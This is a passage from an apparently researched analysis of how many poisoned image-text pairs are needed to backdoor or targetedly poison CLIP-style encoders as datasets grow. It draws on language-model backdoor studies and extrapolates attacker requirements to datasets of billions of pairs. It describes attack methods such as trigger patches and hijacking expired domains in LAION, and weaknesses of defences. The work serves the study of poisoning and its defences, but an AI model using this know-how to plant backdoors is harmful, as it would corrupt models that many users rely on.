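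The effect disappeared when the comparison included only pairs followed by similar amounts of training. Going from 8 million to 32 million addresses then raised retention by 0.12 nats (a measure of how much more likely the right answer has become), whereas before this adjustment it had lowered retention by 0.09 to 0.67 nats. These figures cover only the first part of each address's code, where the task was equally hard for every dataset. They support the forgetting model, in which extra clean data matter only because they add training steps.

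The same experiments support counting steps rather than examples. When the batch size ranged from half to four times the original and the learning rate (the size of each update) changed in proportion, the models forgot at the same rate per unit of learning rate summed over steps. A developer who uses larger batches without raising the learning rate takes fewer steps per epoch, so the model forgets less. But *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) found that a model also learns less from each example in a large batch. This lowers *a* in the forgetting model, which could cancel the benefit to the attacker.

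Some evidence supports using the same a for every exposure. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a model gained about as much from each encounter with a fact however often it had seen the fact before. But repeating an example can teach the model less than adding a new one. In *Octen-WebGR*, some addresses got 16 exposures each. The model answered 18.6% of new queries correctly when those exposures were 2 queries repeated 8 times, and 30.6% when they were 16 different queries. A backdoor must work on images the model hasn't seen, so 300 poisoned pairs over 10 epochs would probably be more effective than 100 pairs over 30, although the two are equal in the forgetting model when λS is small.

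The least certain assumption is that forgetting is exponential. In *Octen-WebGR*, when the amount of training after a pair increased sixfold, the models kept 65% to 72% of what they had gained from it. If forgetting instead follows a power law, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.2. Adding up the exposures as before then shows that the required number of poisoned pairs grows as N^0.2 when the number of epochs is fixed. Ten times as much data would require about 1.6 times as many poisoned pairs, and the required number would never approach the proportional growth expected under full dilution.

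Forgetting may also stop before it is complete. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that a language model's memory of a batch levelled off above zero. Training on the same batch again at intervals hardly raised that level, so any permanent traces left by each exposure may not add up. If they did, the required number of poisoned examples would rise for a while and then become constant again.

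These studies measured how well models retain facts or exact text. Nobody has measured a and λ for a backdoor in a contrastive encoder, so we don't know where the bend in the table lies.

### Can an association be too rare to learn?

The forgetting model assumes that every exposure strengthens the link, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed short biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained language models with 70 million parameters on the mixture. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The models began to learn the facts only when the share exceeded about 30%.

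Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model minimizes its overall loss by using its parameters for whatever prevents the most prediction errors. Storing a fact that comes up too rarely reduces the loss less than modeling web text slightly better, so the model doesn't store it. Whether a fact is common enough to store depends on its share of the training data, so adding clean text can push it below the threshold.

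The same could happen to a backdoor, but probably at a much lower share. At 20%, each biography made up about 0.00006% of the text and contained five unrelated facts. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest run made up 0.00016% and all taught the same rule, which takes far less capacity to store than 1.6 million facts. That run's model was also almost 200 times as large as the one trained on the biographies, and the threshold falls as models grow. If developers enlarge the model along with the dataset, the falling threshold could offset the falling share.

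### Can a stronger trigger make up for a smaller share?

An attacker can also make the trigger more conspicuous. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong the trigger must be for a given poisoned share. It studies a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those inputs in the direction of the trigger by a distance α, the trigger strength, and gives them the other class's label.

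In the first version, the neuron can only adjust the weights of fixed features. Training on the poison moves these weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the poisoned share and α is the trigger strength. The trigger also shifts a test image by α, so its effect on the neuron's output is proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant as the share falls, the trigger strength must grow as π^(−1/2).

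In the second version, the neuron can also learn a new feature, as deep networks do, in this case a trigger detector that responds to the square of the shift. Training gives this detector a weight proportional to πα², and its response to a triggered image is proportional to α², so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. As π falls, the required strength therefore grows only as π^(−1/4).

If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, 100 times as much data cuts their share to a hundredth. To offset this dilution, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in a model without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong in one that learns its own features.

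This mechanism doesn't produce a constant count for a fixed trigger, although Seddik and Seddik present it as a mechanism behind the constant count that Souly and colleagues found. If α is fixed, πα⁴ stays constant only if π does. Feature learning lowers the share the attacker needs, but the required count still grows in proportion to the dataset. For Souly and colleagues' models, that would mean almost 22 times as many poisoned documents at the largest size as at the smallest, whereas the actual number changed by a factor of 2.5 at most.

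The theory may overestimate dilution because a single neuron can't fit the poisoned examples without fitting the clean ones slightly worse, and training weights these errors by their shares. A large network may be able to fit both. Manoj and Blum got their constant count of poisoned examples by assuming a classifier that fits every clean and poisoned example without error.

The evidence for the two power laws also comes from much larger poisoned shares than web-scale poisoning would involve. Seddik and Seddik confirmed both laws with 1% to 36% of one class poisoned, using artificial data, some of it generated to match the statistics of real image collections. They also trained ordinary neural networks and found that weaker triggers worked on those that learned features, at every share tested.

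Their calculation assumes that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use, which isn't always possible. An attacker can edit a training image freely but may be limited to a small sticker on a real stop sign. Flynn and colleagues therefore fixed the strength of the trigger in use and varied only its strength α in training. For linear models trained with squared errors, the extent to which the weights point towards the trigger is approximately

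$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{b+c\,\alpha^2}$$

where A and c are proportional to the poisoned share when it is small, and b hardly depends on it. A stronger training trigger helps at first. Beyond some point it makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model barely has to adjust its weights, and the backdoor gets weaker. The ResNet-18 showed the same rise and fall.

The formula implies that the best trigger strength in training grows as the share shrinks, with the same power of −1/2 as in Seddik and Seddik's neuron without feature learning. Even at that strength, h falls with the square root of the share. If the dataset grows 100-fold while the poison count and everything else stay the same, the best training trigger is 10 times as strong, but the weights point towards it only a tenth as much. Strengthening the trigger only in training therefore reduces dilution in these models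 but doesn't remove it.

Both theories also show why a rare trigger helps the attacker. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the required trigger strength is proportional to how much clean data vary in the trigger's direction. (Their text describes the reverse, but the formulas agree with Flynn and colleagues.) A very weak trigger can therefore work even at a small poisoned share if clean images vary little in its direction.

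### How much poison could the best defence withstand?

These results concern ordinary training, in which one model learns from the whole dataset. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider any training method. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence can withstand more than N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. They assume the attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can delete examples as well as add them.

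Wang and colleagues prove one case that shows where N/n comes from. Suppose there are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels. A model can learn an input's label only by seeing that input, which takes about m random examples, so n is about m. In a dataset of N examples, the input appears about N/m times, or about N/n. An attacker who changes all of those labels removes every example of the correct one, so no defence can recover it. They also prove the conjecture when each class's inputs form a round cluster, but not in general.

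A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation can come close to this limit. It splits the training data into groups, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example falls in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If a model needs 50,000 examples to classify an input correctly, a dataset of 3 million provides 60 groups. When all 60 models would otherwise be correct, the attacker must change about 30 votes, which takes at least 30 poisoned examples. With 30 million examples there are 600 groups, and the attacker needs at least 300 poisoned examples.

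Wang and colleagues tested the role of n by changing how efficiently the models learned. Better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, let models on CIFAR-10 reach the same accuracy with half as much data. The defence could then use twice as many groups and withstood about twice as many poisoned examples. On a dataset of traffic-sign images, models needed only a quarter to a third as much data, and the defence withstood more than three times as many poisoned examples.

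A tolerance of N/n, which grows in proportion to the dataset, is consistent with a constant required count because the two apply to different training methods. In ordinary training, a single model is trained on every poisoned example, and their effects can add up however much clean data lies between them. Voting prevents this by training most of the models without most of the poisoned examples.

Suppose 300 poisoned examples are enough to backdoor a model trained in the ordinary way, whatever the size of the dataset, and an attacker plants that many in a dataset of 300 million. The voting defence would split the dataset into 6,000 groups of 50,000 and train one model on each. Even if every poisoned example completely controlled the model trained on it, the attacker would have only 300 of the 6,000 votes. This protection lowers accuracy because each model learns from only 50,000 examples,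 and a larger dataset would add more models without making any of them more accurate.

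## Do the language-model findings carry over to contrastive encoders?

The language-model experiments make it more likely that backdooring CLIP takes a roughly constant number of poisoned pairs, but they provide little evidence about targeted poisoning. Both kinds of model can learn a rare trigger from a few hundred examples. But CLIP usually trains on each poisoned pair many times, and it learns from a pair by comparing it with the others in the same batch. Language models don't make this comparison, and that difference could affect how the required number of poisoned examples grows.

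The table compares the main dataset-size experiment on each kind of model.

| | Carlini and Terzis (CLIP) | Souly and colleagues (language models) |
|---|---|---|
| Count that worked at every size | 300 pairs | 250 documents |
| Count that weakened or failed | 75 pairs, above 1 million pairs | 100 documents, at every size |
| One unit of poison | one image and its caption | about 1,680 tokens |
| Times the model trained on each unit | 30 | 1 |
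| Total exposures | 9,000 | 250 |
| Growth in clean data | 60-fold | 22-fold |
| Lowest share at which the effect held | 0.01% of pairs | 0.00016% of tokens |
| Model size | fixed at 29 million parameters | 600 million to 13 billion, rising with the data |
| Measure of success | similarity of images with the trigger | perplexity of the text after the trigger |

### How much poison did each model get?

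CLIP had 9,000 exposures to poisoned examples, 36 times the language models' 250, although the numbers of distinct examples were similar (300 and 250). Repeating a pair probably has less effect than adding a new one, so the effective difference is likely smaller than 36-fold.

If we count predictions instead, the language models received more poison. CLIP makes two predictions each time it sees a poisoned pair, matching the image to its caption and the caption to its image, for a total of 18,000. A language model learns to predict every token, and the 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000. But most of those tokens are gibberish that follows other gibberish, so only a few per document directly teach the model to start writing gibberish after the trigger.

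A number of poisoned documents therefore can't be converted into an equivalent number of poisoned image-text pairs. The language-model result doesn't imply that 250 pairs would backdoor CLIP. Nor does it imply that 8 pairs would be enough, even though training on them for 30 epochs produces about 250 exposures.

The poisoned shares can't be compared directly either. The language models' lowest share is about 60 times smaller than CLIP's, but each figure is only the share in the largest dataset tested. Neither experiment found a size at which 300 pairs or 250 documents stopped working, so the ratio doesn't show that language models are 60 times easier to poison. The share of poisoned tokens also depends on document length. If half the gibberish in each document were unnecessary, an attacker could remove it and nearly halve that share without changing the number of documents.

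The scaling exponent γ has no units, so we can compare it across the two settings even though the counts and shares mean different things.

### Could either design hide dilution?

In the main language-model runs, the larger models' greater ability to learn could have masked dilution. The runs at a fixed model size are still consistent with an exponent of up to about 0.66. The fine-tuning runs showed almost no dilution, but they started with a trained model, whereas Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP from scratch.

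Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset while keeping the encoder the same size, so a larger encoder can't explain their flat result. But the number of updates that include poison rose with the dataset. At their batch size of 1,024, one epoch on 50,000 pairs has 49 batches, with about six of the 300 poisoned pairs in each. Training for 30 epochs gives about 1,500 updates, all of which include poison. On 3 million pairs, most batches that contain poison have only one poisoned pair, and about 8,500 updates include poison.

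Souly and colleagues suspect that language models need a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for an attack to succeed. If CLIP does too, the attacker got almost six times as many useful updates from the same 9,000 exposures with the largest dataset as with the smallest, which could have offset some dilution.

With 75 poisoned pairs, the number of updates that include poison rises from about 1,150 for a training set of 50,000 pairs to 2,170 for 1 million, but only to 2,220 for 3 million. The z-score stayed high up to 1 million pairs and fell beyond that, so the extra updates may have been compensating for dilution. This is speculative, because nobody has tested whether the number of separate updates that include poison matters for CLIP.

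This problem is mostly absent from the language-model pretraining runs. Even in the runs with the smallest amount of clean text, the poisoned documents were on average more than 20 million tokens apart, so few would have shared a batch.

### How does a contrastive loss treat a poisoned pair?

In CLIP's loss, the effect of a poisoned pair depends on the other pairs in its batch. Let p_jk be the probability that image j gives to caption k. Ignoring the requirement that vectors have length 1, training moves the vector of image j in the direction

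$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\neq j}p_{jk}\,(t_j-t_k)$$

where t_j is the vector of its own caption, t_k that of another caption in the batch, and τ the temperature. The image moves towards its own caption and away from the others, especially those that it currently matches well. Once the wrong captions have little probability left, the image hardly moves.

A larger batch compares each image with more captions from other pairs. Suppose an image's own caption scores 0.3 higher in cosine similarity than every other caption, at CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07. Its own caption then gets 36% of the probability in a batch of 128, 7% in a batch of 1,024 and 0.2% in a batch of 32,768. Training with a large batch therefore keeps pulling the image in a poisoned pair toward its false caption for longer. But the loss is an average over the batch, so each pair also counts for less.

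Poisoned pairs can interfere with one another. When two images with the trigger share a batch, training pulls each image towards its own banana caption and pushes it away from the other's, although the attacker wants both images near both captions. Such collisions were common in Carlini and Terzis's smallest dataset but rare in their largest. Huang and colleagues calculate that when 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, a poisoned pair in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one. More clean data can therefore help the attacker by spreading the poisoned pairs out.

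Captions from unpoisoned banana pictures also push the triggered images away. The number of these captions in a batch depends on the batch size and on how common bananas are in the data, but not on the size of the dataset.

A language model has no equivalent of either effect. It picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, so the other documents in the batch don't change which wrong tokens compete with the right one.

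The attacker also needs the false pairs to change the image encoder rather than the text encoder. A larger dataset contains more clean pairs that keep the text embeddings of banana captions stable, which could reduce the number of false pairs needed. A language model has only one network to change, so Souly and colleagues' results can't show how large this effect is.

Finally, CLIP outputs a vector, so an attack's success can depend on the classifier that uses it. Carlini and Terzis also trained simple classifiers on the vectors of 50,000 labelled images. Targeted poisoning fooled these classifiers exactly when it fooled the zero-shot classifier, but a backdoor could fool the zero-shot classifier without fooling the trained one. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs therefore depends partly on how the encoder is used.

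### Does batch size change the required count?

Nobody appears to have varied only the batch size in a poisoning test on CLIP. The closest evidence comes from *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which tested language models that describe computer code. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack's average success rate fell from more than 80% at a batch size of 1 to less than 5% at 32. The suggested reason is that a poisoned example alone in its batch determines the whole update, while clean examples in a larger batch dilute its effect.

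Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, so the models may have learned less of everything. At a batch size of 32, one of the three models wrote very poor summaries, scoring 2.7 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, while the other two stayed above 17. Poor training could explain why the backdoor failed in that model, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other two.

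If CLIP behaved the same way, its original batch size of 32,768 would make poisoning much harder than the batch size of 128 that Bansal and colleagues used. They did need fewer poisoned pairs than Carlini and Terzis, who used batches of 1,024 and reached only 50% success with 300 poisoned pairs. But Huang and colleagues modelled their settings on Carlini and Terzis's and reached 100% success on the same type of encoder with only about 230. That was 0.01% of their dataset, the 2.3 million of CC3M's 3 million pairs whose links still worked. Larger batches are therefore probably not the main reason for Carlini and Terzis's lower success rate.

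### Do other training objectives change poisoning?

Some developers add a self-supervised loss to CLIP's contrastive loss. The added loss trains the image encoder to give similar vectors to an image and an altered copy of it, and trains the text encoder to do the same with captions. This might weaken a backdoor by making the encoders rely less on the link between image and caption.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by training on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, with and without the added loss:

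| Attack | Success with CLIP's loss | Success with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Faint overlay | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% | 88.4% |
| Patch, clean-label | 83.6% | 0.01% |

The added loss barely hindered the first three attacks but stopped the clean-label one. In that attack, the poisoned pictures do show bananas, so an encoder can match them to their captions without using the patch, which may make the patch easier to ignore. Yang and colleagues also found that added losses of this kind don't protect CLIP during pretraining, but their own change to the training procedure cut the success rate of both targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks to 0%.

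In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) found that the added loss can make a backdoor harder to remove. They trained encoders on datasets of 3 million and 6 million pairs, each with 0.05% of the pairs poisoned. Every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, with or without the added loss. They then trained the encoders further on 100,000 clean pairs, using Bansal and colleagues' defence, until the backdoor worked at most 5% of the time.

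Removing the backdoor from an encoder trained on 6 million pairs with CLIP's loss alone left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 24%. With the added loss, removing it lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 13.1%. With 3 million pairs, the drop was smaller, from 17.0% to 14.2%. But the encoders with the added loss used batches of 128 instead of 256 and so trained for twice as many steps, which may also have made the backdoor harder to remove.

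A few poisoned pairs in the supposedly clean data made the backdoor much harder to remove. With 5 poisoned pairs among the 100,000, the backdoor still worked 30% to 50% of the time in encoders that had trained with CLIP's loss alone and kept their original accuracy. For the encoder that had trained with the added loss on 3 million pairs, the success rate never fell below 90%. Each encoder saw poisoned pairs only 100 times over 20 epochs, so maintaining a backdoor seems to take far less poison than planting one.

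These experiments don't show how the objective affects γ, because Verma and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant as the dataset grew, and Bansal and colleagues tested the added loss at only one dataset size. The results do show that changing the objective can determine whether a given number of poisoned pairs works, at least for the clean-label attack.

The sigmoid loss doesn't make the captions in a batch compete, so in this respect it is closer to a language model's loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* reports that it handles random noise in the images, the captions or their pairing better than CLIP's usual loss. This is only weak evidence that it resists poisoning, because random errors pull the encoder in different directions and partly cancel out, while poisoned pairs all teach the same association. There seems to be no published poisoning test of the sigmoid loss.

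### How much should the language-model results count?

The main reason to expect backdoors to behave similarly in contrastive encoders is that the trigger, whether a phrase or an image patch, hardly ever appears in clean data. Both experiments also suggest a threshold above which extra clean data make little difference. The language-model result has held for different behaviours and in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it probably doesn't depend on one setup.

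A CLIP model trained on a larger dataset also provides a hint. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption, and suspected that they act as an accidental backdoor. They searched for a small pattern that would make CLIP match any picture to this caption. The pattern they found for their own encoder worked 92.4% of the time, and another worked 98.9% of the time on a public encoder trained on 12 million pairs. But they don't report how many copies of the cake picture the larger dataset contains, and a search like this can find patterns that work even on a model without a backdoor.

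The findings may not carry over, mainly because CLIP's loss could raise or lower γ. An image trigger can also be too weak to learn. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 75 of 3 million pairs, a 2×2-pixel patch had no effect, and the attack began to work only at 4×4. Clean images may contain patterns that resemble a small or faint trigger, and a larger dataset would include more of these images.

The language-model results should therefore moderately raise confidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor CLIP stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Suppose someone who has seen only the CLIP experiments considers a near-constant count and substantial dilution equally likely. If they think there is a 50% chance that both kinds of model respond to extra clean data in the same way, and otherwise ignore the language-model results, their confidence in a near-constant count rises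 from 50% to 75%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about partial dilution, since full dilution would require CLIP to behave very differently from language models.

The language-model results provide little evidence about targeted poisoning. All of Souly and colleagues' attacks used a rare trigger, whereas targeted poisoning has to change how CLIP handles an ordinary photo that resembles many others in the data. They didn't test a closer equivalent, which would be planting a false answer to one ordinary question in a language model whose clean training text contains related facts.

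The CLIP evidence also suggests that the number of poisoned pairs needed is not near-constant. The 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million had five times as many exposures as the 3 in 3 million (450 against 90) but succeeded half as often, though noisier captions may be partly responsible. Someone who is 30% confident that targeted poisoning needs a near-constant number of pairs, and who sees a 10% chance that the language-model results apply, should raise that confidence only to 37%.

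## What happens when training uses billions of pairs?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the poison count in a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs or more, so the scaling exponent γ at that size is unknown. One study poisoned a dataset of 400 million pairs, but it tested only one poison count and used no trigger. Its result suggests that targeted poisoning is unlikely to need the same number of poisoned pairs at every dataset size, but it doesn't settle whether backdoors do. For datasets of billions of pairs, we can only extrapolate from small experiments, and the answer depends heavily on how developers train their encoders and filter their data.

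### A test on 400 million pairs

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested an attacker who controls images but not captions. The public dataset LAION-400M contains captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. Someone who takes over an expired web domain can therefore change the images that developers download from it.

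The researchers simulated this on their own copy of the data. For each of ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the class name and replaced their images with one unrelated photo. The trained model should then label that photo an apple. They also attacked ten harmless photos using captions labeled unsafe in the dataset, so that a CLIP-based safety filter would block those photos.

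To save computation, they attacked all 20 photos in one training run, which trained a ViT-B/32 encoder for 32 epochs with a batch size of 3,072. The attack worked on 6 of the 10 photos with a target class and on 9 of the 10 that the safety filter was meant to block. The 1,000 poisoned pairs for each photo made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

Full dilution (γ = 1) fits this result. Carlini and Terzis's 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, so under full dilution, 400 pairs in 400 million would succeed as often. The 1,000 pairs used succeeded 60% of the time. Nobody tried fewer pairs at this size, so the comparison shows only that γ is at most about 1.2.

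A constant count of poisoned pairs fits less well. In Yao and colleagues' attacks on single photos, success levelled off above 90% with 35 poisoned captions per photo in a million pairs. If 35 were also enough in 400 million pairs, 1,000 poisoned pairs should have worked on nearly every photo, but 4 of the 10 class targets failed. If a 90% success rate takes more than 1,000 poisoned pairs in 400 million, γ is above about 0.56 over this range.

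That lower limit is uncertain because, with only ten photos, a 60% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 83%. Yao and colleagues also chose their captions carefully, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to use existing ones, and a caption containing the word "apple" may be about a computer. The attack on the safety filter did better, perhaps because it is easier. The filter blocks any photo that is close enough to one of several unsafe concepts, while an attack on a class label succeeds only if the photo is closer to the target class than to the 999 others.

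The training run also gave the attacker unusually many exposures. Each photo appeared 32,000 times over about 4.2 million steps, whereas most recent encoders train on each pair far fewer times.

Backdoor research has continued to use far fewer pairs. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) still planted its CLIP backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on 500,000 pairs, as Bansal and colleagues had done two years earlier.

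### How developers train the largest encoders

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Google DeepMind encoders with up to 1 billion parameters. The training dataset, WebLI, contains 10 billion images and 12 billion captions in 109 languages. Training covers 40 billion examples, roughly four passes through the images, in batches of about 32,000. The main loss is the sigmoid loss. A second loss trains the image encoder to support caption writing, and for the last 20% of training the developers add self-supervised losses that use only images.

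Meta's largest Perception Encoder has about 2 billion parameters and uses the same kind of loss as the original CLIP. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 86 billion samples drawn from 5.4 billion pairs, or about 16 passes through the data. They argue that contrastive training benefits from repetition because each pair appears in a new batch every time, so the encoder compares it with different captions. The same reasoning would apply to a poisoned pair, so repetition might help an attacker more in contrastive training than in language models, though nobody has tested this.

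*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended an English dataset of 2.5 billion pairs to more than 300 languages. It increased the number of pairs seen during training in proportion to the added data, so the number of passes over the data stayed about the same.

The largest dataset so far contains 100 billion pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained Google encoders on all of it and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every encoder saw up to 100 billion examples, which meant up to 100 passes over the 1 billion sample, 10 over the 10 billion sample and 1 over the full dataset.

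Newer encoders still use contrastive training. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Meta encoder on public Facebook and Instagram posts. They report a final image dataset of about 10 billion pairs, though they also report more than 15 billion. Contrastive training came last, after the encoder was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images and then to predict hashtags. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), which extends one encoder to images, video and audio, still uses the sigmoid loss.

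The table compares several of these training runs with Carlini and Terzis's. The figures for CLIP, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP) come from *Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining* (2024). The last column shows how many poisoned pairs would produce the same 9,000 exposures as Carlini and Terzis's 300 pairs.

| Training run | Distinct pairs | Passes | Batch size | Steps | Poisoned pairs for 9,000 exposures |
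|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 30 | 1,024 | 88,000 | 300 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 32 | 32,000 | 390,000 | 280 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.3 billion | 17 | 160,000 | 240,000 | 530 |
| MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 5 | 32,000 | 390,000 | 1,760 |
| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion | 16 | 131,000 | 660,000 | 560 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 4 | 32,000 | 1.2 million | 2,250 |
| Google's largest dataset | 100 billion | 1 | 32,000 | 3.1 million | 9,000 |

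If a poisoning attack's success depended only on how many times the model trained on poisoned pairs, dataset size would be a poor guide to how many pairs an attacker needs. Perception Encoder's dataset is more than twice as large as MetaCLIP's, but an attacker would need only a third as many poisoned pairs because Perception Encoder trains on each pair three times as often.

The number of passes is also an average, and some pairs get many more than others. Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of SigLIP 2's training pairs from English web pages. Only about 35% of Google's 100-billion-pair dataset is English. If WebLI has a similar mix, each English pair in SigLIP 2 gets about ten passes, and most pairs in other languages get one or none. In a separate experiment, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raised the share of Maori pairs from about 0.001% to 1%, so the encoder saw each one roughly 1,000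 times as often.

### What changes between 3 million and 10 billion pairs?

A run the size of SigLIP 2's makes 4 passes over 10 billion pairs with a batch size of 32,768. Its dataset is about 3,300 times as large as the one in Carlini and Terzis's run, but it takes only 14 times as many steps (1.2 million versus 88,000), because its batches are 32 times as large and it makes 7.5 times fewer passes over the data.

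For an attacker with 300 poisoned pairs, total exposures fall from 9,000 in the small run to 1,200 in the large run. Exposures also become less frequent, dropping from about one every 10 steps to about one every 1,000, and each poisoned pair in the large run shares its batch with more than 32,000 other pairs.

The number of poisoned pairs the larger run would need depends on which of these changes matters. If the attack needs 9,000 exposures, regardless of when they occur, it needs 2,250 pairs, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.25 between these two runs. Forgetting would raise the number, up to about 31,000 in the simple forgetting model, because one pass through the data now takes about 100 times as many steps.

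Both figures assume that each exposure to a poisoned pair affects the encoder as much in a large batch as in a small one. Because the loss is averaged, a poisoned pair might have only 1/32 of the effect in a batch 32 times as large. The attack would then need between 72,000 and 1 million pairs, with the upper figure the same as under full dilution. However, a larger batch also pulls each image more strongly toward its own caption, and developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size. An experiment that varied only the batch size would narrow this range considerably, and it could use a dataset of a few million pairs.

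Some features of recent training could weaken a trigger without changing the number of exposures. To save computation, Bolya and colleagues start with small images and increase the resolution later. In the runs they used to tune their method, 10 billion of 24 billion samples were only 98 pixels wide. At that size, Carlini and Terzis's 16-pixel patch shrinks to 7 pixels. Bolya and colleagues also crop images heavily at random, which must sometimes cut off a patch in the corner. The encoder would then sometimes see a poisoned pair's false caption without the trigger.

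Small encoders often get further training. Bolya and colleagues fine-tune theirs to reproduce the similarity scores that the largest encoder gives to images and captions. A backdoor in the large encoder could pass to the small one this way, but only if some of the images used for fine-tuning carry the trigger.

### How many poisoned pairs would a larger dataset need?

The next table extrapolates from a required count P* of 300 in 3 million pairs to show what each value of γ would imply. Nobody has tested these numbers. The exponent 0.3 is one of those that fit Carlini and Terzis's z-scores.

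| Scaling exponent γ | P* at 400 million pairs | P* at 10 billion | P* at 100 billion | Share at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.000003% |
| 0.3 | about 1,300 | about 3,400 | about 6,800 | 0.00003% |
| 0.5 | about 3,500 | about 17,300 | about 55,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |

Small errors in γ make a large difference over this range of dataset sizes. Each increase of 0.1 in γ multiplies the required count at 10 billion pairs by about 2.25. The backdoor tests on CLIP cover only a 60-fold range, and extrapolating from 3 million to 10 billion pairs spans about twice that range on a logarithmic scale.

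The starting point is uncertain too, since poisoning took no more than 75 pairs with Bansal and colleagues' training recipe. Starting from 75 would divide every count in the table by four. Poisoning a larger encoder might also take fewer pairs. If the required count halved with every tenfold increase in encoder size, an encoder with 2 billion parameters would take about 3.5 times fewer pairs than one with 30 million. These adjustments are small compared with the difference between 300 pairs and a million.

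The required count could also stay constant at first and rise later, as in the forgetting model. If it stayed at 300 up to 100 million pairs and then rose in proportion to the dataset, it would reach 30,000 at 10 billion pairs, 100 times the figure in the table's first row.

The table doesn't apply to targeted poisoning, which has needed far fewer pairs in small datasets. Carlini and Terzis reached a 40% success rate with 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million. Under full dilution, where the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the dataset, the same success rate would require 10,000 pairs in 10 billion. Even if dilution is only partial, the test on LAION-400M makes a number in the hundreds or thousands more plausible than one close to 3.

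### Which poisoned pairs reach the encoder?

So far, P and N have meant the pairs that the encoder trains on. Developers collect far more pairs than that and discard most of them. An attacker may therefore have to publish many more poisoned pairs than the attack requires in the training set, and how many more depends on the type of filtering.

Deduplication removes repeated images or image-caption pairs. A targeted attack relies on one photo with many captions, so keeping only one copy of each image would reduce hundreds of poisoned pairs to one, and the attack would fail unless one pair were enough. Backdoor pairs usually show different pictures that share only a small patch, so deduplication wouldn't treat them as copies. Removing only pairs in which both the image and the caption match would leave most poisoned pairs of either kind in the dataset.

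This kind of cleaning is easy to confuse with removing test images from the training data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed images that also appear in more than 90 standard tests, so that the encoder couldn't score well by having trained on them. This doesn't remove repeated images that aren't in the tests.

**Similarity filters** use an existing encoder to score how well each image matches its caption, and discard pairs below a threshold. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.25. This and a small change to the loss raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. A photo of a dog with a caption about basketballs should get a low score, so the filter should remove many false pairs. It is unlikely to remove clean-label pairs, because their captions are correct.

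But the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried the method on a million pairs from CC3M. They chose thresholds to remove a given fraction of the poisoned pairs, which a developer could do only by knowing which pairs were poisoned. Every threshold they tried also discarded a very large fraction of the clean pairs. They concluded that the filter doesn't work for training from scratch.

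That loss of data matters less to a developer with far more data than the encoder can use. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' filter kept 5 billion English pairs from a raw dataset of 100 billion pairs in many languages. A developer who already discards that much could set a strict threshold and lose little more training data, although quality may suffer somewhat. Training on the filtered data improved results on standard Western test images but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. Partly for this reason, Chuang and colleagues use no similarity filter.

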